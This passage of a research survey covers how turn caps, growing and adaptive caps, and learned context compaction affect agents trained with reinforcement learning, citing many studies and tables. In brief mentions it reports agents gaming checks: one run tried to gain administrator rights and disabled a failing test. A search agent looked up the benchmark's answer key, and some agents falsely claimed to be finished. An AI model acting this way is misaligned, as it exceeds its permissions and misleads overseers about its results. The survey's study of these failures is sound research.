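| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 9 | 6 | 36% |

In most settings, the agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra turns on verification and most of the rest on reading code. They seldom edited the source again, but some of those edits broke it. Between 1 and 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one.

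Some of this checking is reasonable, because the agent can't see the hidden tests. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8 percent of the tasks, but by Cim and colleagues' figures it would have solved about 36 percent if it had submitted straight after its first edit. On a set of tasks in nine programming languages, Laguna-XS.2 would have solved about 25 percent instead of 48. The agents gained from continuing, but they couldn't tell when the gains had ended.

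The cap put little pressure on these successful runs, since at most 4 percent of them reached a turn or context limit. Laguna-XS.2 had the highest cap and the longest lag, but it is a different model. Its developers also penalized ending an episode after too few tool calls, which may have encouraged long episodes too.

Loops are more common among weak agents on hard tasks. Gandhi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a cap of 16 turns and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a cap of 64. The model failed all five attempts on 77 tasks. It repeated the same commands on 30 of these and ran out of turns on 20, with 11 tasks included in both counts. On the remaining 38, it stopped early with a wrong answer.

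*Terminal-World* (2026) describes a typical loop. An agent correctly noticed that the terminal was stuck waiting for the end of a multi-line input, but when its first attempt to escape failed, it kept repeating that attempt. The paper also lists premature completion as a frequent error, with agents relying on superficial signs of success.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues deliberately added faults, such as a read-only source folder, to 102 repair tasks, making some impossible to complete. They then ran eight models with a cap of 80 turns. Agents typically had enough evidence of the fault by about turn 8. Where only outside help could remove the fault, 33.5 percent of runs still continued to a limit, almost always the 80-turn cap. In one of these runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash had evidence by turn 5 that it couldn't write to the folder, but it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and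 disabled the failing test.

When agents were given a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up their turns fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The effect was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder, which rarely used the tool. A few agents also handed over problems that a retry would have fixed. The original tools already let agents finish and mark their work as unverified, so much of the change came from telling them explicitly that asking for help was acceptable.

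### How the rates change during reinforcement learning

In most of the available runs, testing became more common as training proceeded, the opposite of what we would expect if limits taught agents to cut corners. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on code repair and compared 420 episodes from the start of training with 420 from the end. By the end, the agent ran the test suite more often and was more likely to finish with an explicit submission. Their update kept incomplete episodes and masked only those that failed for technical reasons.

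*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* reports that, with the tools held fixed, the number of test runs per episode fell by 45 percent from the first pass through the training tasks to the second, although the agent had a testing tool and received reminders to use it. The turn cap may have contributed, since the GRPO-trained agent came close to it on average, but Tang and colleagues do not consider the cause established. They responded by changing the tool that prepares the patch so that it runs related tests automatically. An agent trained with this and other late tool changes solved 2 to 5 percentage points more tasks than one that kept the earlier tools.

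Reinforcement learning lengthened episodes in one study and shortened them in another. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks with a reward for each check passed, and episodes doubled in length. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the trained agent needed about a third fewer turns on a set of 113 coding tasks. Before training, many of that agent's failures had been near misses, with the median failed run passing 86 percent of the target tests. The agent's own tests had also been too narrow.

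| Study | Measure | Before or early | After or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Episodes that run the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Episodes with an explicit submission | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| *CodeMidas* | Different checking commands after an edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| *CodeMidas* | Exploration calls | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Test runs per episode | 2.87 | 1.58 |
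| Yang, Shi and colleagues | Turns per training episode | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| *Cross-Benchmark Transfer* | Median turns per task | 150 | 98 |

Longer episodes can bring more solutions but also more stalling. After reinforcement learning, the T1 model solved 64.0 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4 percent, and its average number of turns rose from 31.5 to 94.4. On six of the tasks it failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks. Four other failures reached the 500-turn ceiling.

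In *RTPO* (2026), an agent that handled airline customer-service requests with tools stalled at first, then ended episodes too hastily as training went on. The first column of percentages below shows what remains after subtracting both kinds of failure.

| Training step | Solved | Ended normally but failed | Never reached an ending | Failed within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 47% | 38% | 25% |
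| 20 | 38% | 53% | 9% | 41% |
| 30 | 50% | 47% | 3% | 41% |
| 40 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| 50 | 41% | 59% | 0% | 59% |

Up to step 40, the agent finished more episodes and solved more tasks. After that, success fell and quick failures nearly doubled. By step 50, every episode finished, but every failure came within five turns, and the average failed episode had shrunk from 13.3 turns to 2.8. The paper suggests that over-optimization on a small set of tasks may be the reason. Counting only unfinished episodes would have shown steady improvement throughout.

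### Telling the causes apart

An agent may submit early, skip tests or stall because of the cap, but it may also do so because it misjudges its own work, copies habits from its training examples, or cannot solve the task.

The clearest evidence on habits comes from Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 59,000 examples of a stronger model's work, and varied how much of each example they kept, from the first 4K tokens to the first 16K. The study used supervised training on these demonstrations, not reinforcement learning, and did not vary a turn cap.

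Each version attempted every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times. Dang and colleagues divided the successes into those with no command error (failure avoided) and those in which the agent recovered from one (failure repaired). The sorting is mechanical, so a mistyped file name counts as an error.

| Length of examples | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
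| Failure avoided | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Failure repaired | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Average turns in a success | – | – | 10.8 | 12.7 |

The 4K model tended to stop after something went wrong. On a task with a faulty web scraper, it dismissed the wrong output as acceptable or edited the report instead of the data. Cutting examples at 4K removes the endings of longer ones, so this model learned how to finish only from short episodes. The 16K model recovered more often on tasks where failure was unavoidable, but it also continued when it should have stopped. On the scraper task, it often had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or kept correcting it. Demonstrations alone can therefore produce both early stopping and stalling, with the same model and the same tests.

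The training method can also shift the balance between stalling and stopping too early, even when the cap stays the same. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), language-model agents control simulated robots for at most 100 turns. After supervised training, 36.6 percent of 800 episodes hit a limit, mostly while repeating actions, and 1.0 percent ended too early. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 31.6 and 2.6 percent. When the model instead learned from specialist versions of itself, they were 20.3 and 6.8 percent.

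Weak ability can also cause an agent to hit the cap or submit a wrong answer early. Across three agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified lasted 22 to 74 turns longer on average than successful ones. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted 47 failed runs from intermediate points to find when success had become unlikely. The decisive turn came at a median of 28 percent of the way through and was never the last turn, so a higher cap would probably have rescued few of the runs that ended at the cap. Gandhi and colleagues attribute many of their agent's early wrong answers to missing knowledge of fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics.

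Poor judgement is the most likely reason that agents falsely report being finished with 20 minutes left, or spend a long time checking a correct patch. It probably also explains some of the correct patches that Song and colleagues' agents never submitted. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the reward, though, because masking can also lead an agent to keep testing.

None of these studies varies only the training cap and counts the three behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues changed the cap only between training and testing, so their agent's early endings could come from training with 16 turns or from not knowing the answer. The curve of solved tasks against turn limits in *SWE-smith* comes from a single run with 75 turns. The researchers assumed that an agent that submitted at turn *n* would have failed under any lower limit, so the curve doesn't account for agents that work differently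 when turns are scarce.

A direct test would be to train the same starting model under a low turn cap and a high one, then run both versions under both caps. If the version trained with few turns still skipped tests when it had many, it would have learned a lasting habit from the cap. If both versions skipped tests only when few turns were left, they would be responding to the current limit.

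## Fixed, growing and adaptive caps during training

Under a low cap, episodes use little compute and rewards arrive often, but the agent is never rewarded for a solution that takes more turns than the cap allows. A high cap allows those solutions, but it also lets failed episodes run much longer and makes each reward less informative, because GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same advantage. One decisive command is a tenth of what the update reinforces in a successful 10-turn episode but a fiftieth in a 50-turn one, so the agent needs more episodes to distinguish the useful turns from the rest.

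The better cap can change as the agent improves. Suppose half of the training tasks take 8 turns to solve and half take 25, and every failed attempt runs to the cap. At first the agent solves 40 percent of the short tasks and, if the cap allows, 10 percent of the long ones. Later these rates rise to 90 and 50 percent.

| Agent | Turn cap | Successes per 100 episodes | Turns spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|
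| Early | 10 | 20 | 48 |
| Early | 30 | 25 | 101 |
| Later | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| Later | 30 | 70 | 27 |

For the early agent, the high cap adds 5 successes but more than doubles the number of turns per success. For the later agent, it adds 25 successes and increases turns per success by only a third. This supports starting with a low cap and raising it later in training. Keeping the cap at 10 turns keeps turn use low throughout but loses half of the tasks.

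### Web tasks: caps of 5, 10 and 20 turns

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map service. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 750 tasks with caps of 5, 10 and 20 turns, and tested it on 62 others with a cap of 30. Most WebArena tasks take about six turns.

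The training method was filtered behaviour cloning. The agent attempts tasks, and training discards the failed attempts and makes the actions in the remaining ones more likely. A cut-off episode therefore has no direct effect on the model, much as with loss masking.

The agent trained with a cap of 5 learned fastest, but its success rate then fell with further training. At evaluation it had 30 turns but often stopped early, because it had imitated only successes of at most five turns. The method doesn't penalize cut-offs, so a penalty can't explain the early stopping. Shen and colleagues add that a low cap yields fewer and shorter successes, which leaves less data to learn from and makes overfitting more likely.

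With a cap of 20, episodes grew longer but learning was slow. Shen and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agent at first associated actions such as going back or trying random links with success, and needed several rounds of training to recover. Agents trained with higher caps did better on the shop's administration pages, which require exploration, but the cap made little difference on the simpler forum tasks.

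### Rules for raising the cap

Developers who raise the cap during training need a rule for when to raise it and by how much. In the formulas below, K is the cap, t is the training step, and K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest caps allowed. ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number.

| Rule | Cap at training step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed increment δ per step | min(K_min + δt, K_max) | From 10, adding 0.2 per step: 20 at step 50, 50 at step 200 |
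| Multiples at stage boundaries, with T steps per stage | min(K_min × (⌊t/T⌋ + 1), K_max) | 10, then 20, then 30 |

Shen and colleagues tested two growing caps on WebArena, both starting at 10 turns and limited to 30. The additive schedule raised the cap by one turn per round of training. The multiplicative schedule, despite its name, raised it by ten turns per round until it reached 30. After ten rounds, the agent succeeded on 32.3 percent of test tasks with the multiplicative schedule and 29.5 percent with the additive one, up from 23.8 percent before training.

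That difference amounts to fewer than two of the 62 tasks. The additive schedule reached only 19 turns by the tenth round, so the two runs differed in how high the cap rose as well as in how it grew. A fixed cap of 20 scored nearly 3 points below the multiplicative schedule.

The larger experiments are better evidence. Shen and colleagues generated 128,000 synthetic tasks on public websites and 11,000 on WebArena's sites, and used a second model to judge which attempts succeeded. They compared the growing cap with fixed caps of 10 and 30 on all 812 WebArena tasks and 427 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites.

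| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed cap of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed cap of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Growing cap, 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

After training with a fixed cap of 30, the agent did worse on WebVoyager than it had before training. Its episodes quickly grew longer as it began exploring aimlessly. With a fixed cap of 10, episodes kept getting shorter. With the growing cap, they shortened at first, then lengthened once the cap had reached 30.

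The growing cap did better on some sites and worse on others. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the agent trained with it solved 57.1 percent of tasks, against 25.7 percent with a fixed cap of 10. On Amazon and GitHub, the fixed cap of 10 was ahead by about 26 points on each, though each site has only about 33 tasks. In the logs, the agent trained with a growing cap sometimes left the site to search the web when a built-in filter would have been enough, then got sidetracked by the results, which may explain its lower scores.

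### A cap that follows the agent's successes

A schedule's growth rate and highest cap have to be chosen before anyone knows how many turns the tasks need. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the cap from the lengths of the agent's successful episodes. It uses two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which agents complete requests through several rounds of function calls.

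Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B with fixed caps from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, the validation score, based on the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17 percent at a cap of 10 to about 60 percent at a cap of 30, then stayed level up to a cap of 60. On BFCL, the plateau ran from 20 to 50 turns. The researchers call the start of the plateau the effective interaction frontier, beyond which a higher cap adds computation but no more successes.

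The adaptive rule tries to keep the cap near that point. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks under the current cap K. Attempts that reach the cap earn 0, and GRPO updates the model as usual.
2. The software adds the length of each successful episode to a list of the 100 most recent ones.
3. If the list has at least 20 entries, the software finds its 90th percentile P, the length within which 90 percent of the successes finished. The target cap is P + 10, kept between 5 and 50.
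4. The new cap is 0.9 × K + 0.1 × the target.

If the cap is 15 and P is 14, the target is 24 and the next cap is 15.9. If the cap is 50 and P is 24, the target is 34 and the next cap is 48.4. The cap stops changing when it equals P + 10, at which point 90% of successful runs finish with at least ten turns left. If there are too few successful runs to measure P, the cap does not change.

The paper calls the ten extra turns headroom. Without them, the target could never raise the cap, because no successful run can be longer than the cap it was produced under. When Zhang and colleagues removed the headroom, the cap shrank to about 7 turns and the success rate on AppWorld fell to 15 percent.

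The next table gives the average success rate over eight attempts per task at the end of training. The linear schedule raised the cap from 10 to 50 turns, reaching 50 only on the last of 200 training steps. The staged schedule raised it from 15 to 20, 30 and then 50 turns.

| Cap in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
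| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Linear schedule | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Staged schedule | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Adaptive | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The adaptive cap scored highest in every column. Its largest lead, 10 points on AppWorld with the 14-billion-parameter model, comes from a single run of each method. With the smaller model, it led the best schedule by 2 to 3 points, which is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

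The adaptive cap also saved computation. With it, the 7B model reached a 50 percent success rate on AppWorld after 36 million tokens of episodes, compared with 50 million under the fixed cap of 50 and 74 million under the linear schedule. With the 14B model, each training step used up to 25 percent fewer tokens than under the fixed cap of 50. However, the 7B model's peak scores on AppWorld were almost the same under the adaptive and fixed caps, at 56.9 and 56.5 percent, apparently on the best-of-eight measure. Much of the adaptive cap's lead at the end of training came from the fixed run's decline after its peak.

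It is hard to attribute the gains to finding the right cap. The table doesn't include a fixed cap of 30 turns, which is where the plateau on AppWorld begins and close to where the adaptive cap ended, at about 28. Also, when Zhang and colleagues varied the headroom and the speed of adjustment, four runs ended with caps between 27.6 and 28.7 turns, but their success rates ranged from 25 to 39 percent, so the path the cap took, or chance, evidently mattered as well. Nor had the cap fully settled in the main setting, where its standard deviation over the last 50 steps was about 13 turns.

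The rule also measures how long successful episodes last, which can be more turns than they need. An agent that keeps checking finished work lengthens its successful episodes and so raises its own cap. If the reward is undiscounted, nothing in the rule counteracts this. Another limitation, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that one cap applies to every task, so easy tasks may get more turns than they need and hard ones too few.

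### Staged increases for search agents

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise the cap by a set amount after every fixed number of training steps. Their most detailed test of the cap used question answering with a search engine. With a fixed cap of 10 turns, reward rose quickly and then collapsed. With a fixed cap of 5, training was stable but reward levelled off. With the staged cap, reward rose more slowly at first but ended highest. In their view, reward collapsed because longer episodes vary more in outcome and make it harder to credit the right action, so the agent picks up habits that only happened to accompany success.

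They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the staged increase in five environments, with these success rates:

| Environment | Fixed cap | Staged cap |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Simulated science experiments (SciWorld) | 50.5% | 57.0% |

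The staged cap did better each time, but by small margins. The WebArena scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 test tasks, so the gain there is probably two tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about the WebArena baseline, which its text gives as 16 percent. Xi and colleagues set the stage boundaries from the total length of the original run and didn't tune them, so they at least didn't pick the schedule to fit the test results.

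*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used much higher caps. Its 9-billion-parameter agent answers questions about images by searching the web, reading pages and looking up similar pictures. The cap was 25 turns for the first 5 training steps, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10. Collecting the 512 episodes for each step took an average of 14.8 minutes under the 25-turn cap and 25.3 minutes afterwards, so an unproductive step wasted more computing time at the higher caps.

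For comparison, Tai and colleagues trained the agent with a cap of 75 from the start. Its early validation scores were about the same as with a cap of 25, but they later fell.

The fall is weak evidence against the high cap, because that run trained the agent partly on guidance from a larger model. A 25-turn run that kept such guidance for ten steps also got worse, while the main run dropped it after five. After training stalled, Tai and colleagues also lowered the learning rate and strengthened the incentive for varied behaviour for the main run's last five steps. The experiment therefore supports starting with a low cap to save time, but it doesn't show how much the growing cap contributed to the final result.

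### Caps for coding agents

Code repair needs more turns than most of these tasks. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with a text game whose tasks take at least four steps. In the game, raising the cap from 6 steps to 8 increased success from 55 to 73 percent, but raising it further, up to 16, made little difference. In SWE-Gym, a collection of code-repair tasks, raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 increased success from 3 to 22 percent. The code-repair runs with more calls also had a longer context, so the extra turns may not explain the whole increase.

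Many coding projects keep the same cap throughout training. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) caps episodes at 50 turns and masks those that reach the cap. Liufu and colleagues allow 100 turns per attempt and can start a second attempt, with evidence from the first, if the first fails. This gives hard tasks more turns without lengthening any single episode. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* gives stability as another reason to use a lower cap in training than at evaluation. Golubev and colleagues instead raised their cap from 40 to 80 turns, but they changed several other settings at the same time.

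In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) raised and then lowered the turn cap while training a 9-billion-parameter model to repair machine-learning projects into which another agent had inserted bugs. The cap was 40 turns while the bugs were few, and 80 at the start of the hardest stage, where the inserted changes covered 30 to 34 separate blocks of code. After 20 steps, they lowered it to 60 to limit memory use.

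| | First 20 steps, at 80 turns | Next ten steps, at 60 turns | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached the cap | 42% | 81% | 19% |
| Average turns per episode | 67 | – | 45 |

Reward dipped after the cap was lowered from 80 turns, then recovered, and the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the checkpoint Wu and colleagues chose. The agent ended up using fewer turns than the new cap allowed. They conclude that a tighter cap lowers reward only briefly and encourages efficient repairs. They had no parallel run that stayed at 80 turns, so some of the shortening might have happened anyway as the agent improved.

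The setup also made a lower cap less risky than it would be elsewhere. The software graded the repository however the episode ended, and the reward gave partial credit for each bug repaired, so an agent stopped at turn 60 with half the bugs fixed still earned some reward. If every cut-off episode had earned 0, a cap that stopped 81 percent of episodes would have left few successes to learn from.

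Wu and colleagues changed the cap within a single run. None of these coding projects compared a growing cap with a fixed one while keeping other conditions the same. The evidence that growing caps work better comes from web, search and tool-use tasks, most of which take far fewer turns than coding tasks.

### Whether short-cap habits last

The agent that Shen and colleagues trained with a cap of 5 turns still stopped early when it was allowed 30, so a habit learned under a low cap can persist if only the evaluation cap is raised. Further training under a higher cap can undo it. One of their web tasks asks for the baking temperature in a highly rated apple pie recipe. Early in the growing schedule, the agent kept retrying the first recipe it found. After the cap had risen, it tried a second recipe, found no temperature there, returned to the list and found a recipe that met all the conditions.

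A separate test supports the same conclusion. When the agent gave its answer, the software prompted it to check the page and think again. This helped versions from early in training, which tended to stop too soon, more than later ones.

In the *BuggyMLE* run, the adjustment went in the other direction and took only part of one training stage. But every observation included the number of turns left, so the agent may have learned to work faster in general or only when the counter is low. Running the final agent with 80 turns again would help show which.

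### Where the added turns go

On the web tasks, much of the added activity was exploration. Shen and colleagues found that the agent went back to earlier pages and opened the Bing search engine more often once the cap reached 30. The agent also wrote less reasoning before each action. Some of the exploration was wasteful, since the agent often returned to Bing after a failed action instead of looking for another way through the site.

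The agent improved less at checking its results. In one task that asked for a GitHub project created in 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that the date was wrong, and submitted it anyway. The web agent of Xi and colleagues had a different weakness. After reaching the right page, it kept clicking, hovering and scrolling without extracting the answer.

Tai and colleagues' search agent averaged 14.3 tool calls in the first five training steps and 21.7 in the last five, while the cap tripled. Most episodes therefore ended far below the new cap. At every training step they plotted, wrong answers took more calls on average than right ones. Many of the extra turns allowed by a higher cap thus go to searches that are already going badly, although those searches may also be on the hardest questions.

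One episode used all 75 calls. The agent had to identify a hotel from a picture of an event and count the red life rings on a railing by its pool. It spent many calls on the names of celebrities who might be in the picture, and it made the same crop of an image at calls 17 and 71. At call 30, a search on the image's address turned up the benchmark the question came from. The agent then looked for the answer on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. It found the hotel at call 74, through a kind of search it had first tried at call 12, and answered correctly.

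Tai and colleagues deduct 0.1 from the reward for repeated searches, even when the answer is right. Without such a penalty, a correct answer can reinforce the whole episode, including any attempts to find the answer key. A higher cap gives an agent more turns to recover from a bad start, but also more turns in which to come across such shortcuts.

More turns at evaluation may still help. The same project reports 42.3 percent on that benchmark with 75 turns and 35.7 percent with 50. The 50-turn result comes from the formal evaluation, which blocked pages containing the answers, so the extra turns may not explain the whole difference.

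The growth in turns in code repair has several possible causes. Song and colleagues suggest exploration and self-checking as likely reasons for the longer episodes in their run. *SkyRL-Agent* reports a steady rise in code searches per episode and interprets it as the agent learning to rely on search to locate faults. It also describes agents that repeated unproductive actions, lost track of their remaining steps or stopped well before the cap, and the hints added during training to help them recover.

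*SWE-MILE* (2026) gives coding agents credit for intermediate milestones as well as for the final result. Episodes grew longer under every reward it tested, mainly because the training system retried difficult tasks more often over time. They grew most when only the final result was rewarded, and removing the credit for verification milestones noticeably increased the number of turns. Rewarding useful checks directly may therefore keep episodes shorter than rewarding only the final result, perhaps because the agent can learn which checks contribute to a repair rather than merely accompany one.

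## Context limits and learned summarization

A higher turn cap helps only if the agent's context window, the most text its model can process at once, has room for the extra turns. *ACM* (2026), a study of context management, uses a baseline in which an episode ends only when the agent gives a final answer or its context reaches 128K tokens. An agent that fills the window can't read another observation, so it stops without submitting, as it would at a turn cap. Unlike a turn cap, though, the context limit depends on the length of each turn, and reading one long file can use as much of the window as 20 short commands.

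Compaction removes this limit by replacing the older part of the context with a summary. Suppose an agent has a window of 80K tokens and a cap of 250 turns, and uses 800 tokens per turn. Without compaction, the window fills after about 100 turns, so the agent never reaches the turn cap. With three compactions, the agent has four windows, or up to 320K tokens. That would be enough for 400 turns if the summaries took no space, so the agent reaches the turn cap before it runs out of context, and long outputs matter less.

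### The compaction loop

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train coding agents that compact their own context. The loop works as follows:

1. The software checks how much of the window is left. If fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, it triggers a compaction.
2. It adds an instruction to the context asking for a summary, and the agent writes one.
3. It rebuilds the context from the system prompt, the summary and the two most recent turns, which it keeps word for word.
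4. The agent continues from the rebuilt context until it submits, reaches another limit or triggers the next compaction.

Summarization changes the agent's record of how it edited the repository but leaves the edits in place. The instruction for the summary is to include the original request, the files examined or changed, the errors and how the agent dealt with them, important decisions, and pending tasks, with exact commands and error messages where they matter.

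None of the summary's nine headings covers the number of turns used, so an agent that tracks its turns by counting past commands can lose count. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model with a similar loop, but the rebuilt context also includes the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. That number gives the agent a rough idea of how far into the episode it is.

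SUPO, an earlier method from *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), keeps only the task prompt and the summary. It also drops the turn that pushed the context over the threshold, because a very long output might leave too little room for the summary. If the agent needs that output, it has to use another turn to get it again.

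### How the final reward reaches the summary

The agent writes a summary token by token, just as it writes a command, so reinforcement learning can treat the summary as one more action. Lu and colleagues show that the gradient of the expected reward J, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model, is

∇J = E[R × Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)]

R is the terminal reward, and π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ when its context is cₜ. The outer sum runs over the segments between compactions, and the inner sum runs over the actions in each segment, including the summary at its end. The formula is the same as for an episode without compaction, except that cₜ begins with the task and the latest summary.

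For example, an episode of 150 turns with compactions after turns 60 and 120 becomes three segments. The first contains the task, 60 turns and a summary. The second contains the task, that summary, the next 60 turns and a new summary. The third contains the task, the new summary, the last 30 turns and the submission. The training software can process each segment as if it were a separate episode. If the tests pass, the update reinforces all 150 turns and both summaries.

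The group average should still count each episode once. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, each in three segments, and the other six fail in a single segment. If the average counts episodes, it is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of 1.73 after division by the standard deviation. If it counts segments, 6 of the 12 have a reward of 1, so the long successes raise the average to 0.5 and their own advantage falls to 1.0. When Lu and colleagues counted by segment, accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower on both of their test sets.

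The main comparison is between SUPO and ordinary GRPO run in a single context window. The last row comes from *Beyond the Context Window*, a later version of the same work.

| Task | GRPO | SUPO | Tool calls, GRPO | Tool calls, SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym (function calls) | 44.5% (32K) | 47.7% (8 × 4K) | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 39.0% (64K) | 53.0% (3 × 64K) | 6.7 | 19.2 |
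| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 48.0% (32K) | 55.0% (10 × 32K) | 27.8 | 74.9 |

In CodeGym, both methods had 32K tokens in total, and SUPO's lead was four of 128 problems. In the other two rows, SUPO had three and ten times as much total context as the other method, and much of its lead there probably comes from being able to keep working.

In one CodeGym problem, the agent had to compare 13 students' heights two at a time and count the pairs in which the later student was taller. Before training, its summary gave a count of 28 but not which pairs it had compared, so the agent couldn't know where to resume. After training, the summary gave a count of 41 and the next pair to compare, (5, 7). The count was correct for that position, although the summary misstated the last pair compared.

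ReSum, another method from 2025, uses a separate model to write summaries instead of training the agent to write them. In its revised version, *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 30-billion-parameter model trained on more than 9,000 examples of search histories and their summaries. Every segment of the agent's work receives the episode's group advantage, so the agent can learn to work from summaries and to collect information that summarizes well, but the reward doesn't change the summarizer. On three sets of web-search questions, adding summaries without further training raised scores by an average of 4.5 percent, and reinforcement learning added another 8.2 percent.

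### CompactionRL

SUPO and ReSum use GRPO, while CompactionRL uses PPO, with one attempt per task and a critic, a network that predicts reward. Li and colleagues give two reasons for using PPO. First, compaction makes episode lengths vary more, so training would be held up longer by the slowest attempt in each group. Second, attempts at the same task resume from different summaries, and a group average doesn't account for that. The critic reads the current context, so it can predict a lower reward after a poor summary.

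The update averages over tokens instead of segments. Summaries are much shorter than the work they cover, so averaging over segments would give each summary token far more weight than each command token. It would also give more weight to episodes with more compactions.

CompactionRL also adjusts for how far an action is from the final reward. PPO usually passes credit back through an episode with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which weakens the credit slightly for every token it passes. If the software handles each segment separately and puts the final reward at the end of each, an early action appears much closer to the outcome than it was. CompactionRL therefore multiplies a segment's advantages by λᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments and λ is slightly below 1. (The discount factor is 1.) With λ = 1 − 1/15,000, the value the paper's formula gives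 for a 10,000-token response, a segment followed by 15,000 more tokens keeps about 37 percent of its original advantage.

This weakens the update for whatever the agent did before its first summary, which in a coding task is often exploration and setup. A full GAE calculation would leave the critic's signals from within that segment at full strength. Li and colleagues accept the approximate correction because it lets the software process segments in parallel. Removing it lowered the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 66.4 to 63.0 percent, and averaging over segments instead of tokens lowered the score to 60.0 percent.

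They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a 64K-token context window and a 106-billion-parameter model with an 80K-token window, and allowed at most three compactions per episode. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a 200-task subset of SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB), averaged over three runs.

| Reinforcement learning | Compaction at evaluation | SWE, 30B | TB, 30B | SWE, 106B | TB, 106B |
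|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Without compaction | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens masked | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Compaction doesn't always help an agent trained in a single context window. Turning compaction on at evaluation lowered the smaller model's scores on both benchmarks but raised the larger model's. Training on the summary tokens added less than 2 points on SWE-bench Verified (three to four tasks) and 4.5 to 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench.

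Most of the benefit came from the first compaction. The trained 106-billion-parameter model solved 59.1 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with no compaction, 65.3 percent with at most one, and 66.4 percent with at most three. The context limit evidently stopped some repairs that needed only a little more context.

A larger window is an alternative to compaction. The same model, trained and evaluated with a single 160K window, solved 64.0 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench and 22.1 percent in Terminal-Bench. CompactionRL did better with four 80K windows, although these allow up to twice as much total context. When Li and colleagues gave the CompactionRL agent one 160K window instead, its SWE-bench score fell to 61.8 percent, so some of what it had learned was useful only with compaction.

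The CompactionRL paper also reports results for the larger model trained with the paper's own implementation of SUPO, on about the same number of tokens. That model reached 61.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, 4.6 and 4.9 points lower than with CompactionRL. The paper attributes the difference to the critic. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, have since used CompactionRL in its training.

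### Testing the summaries

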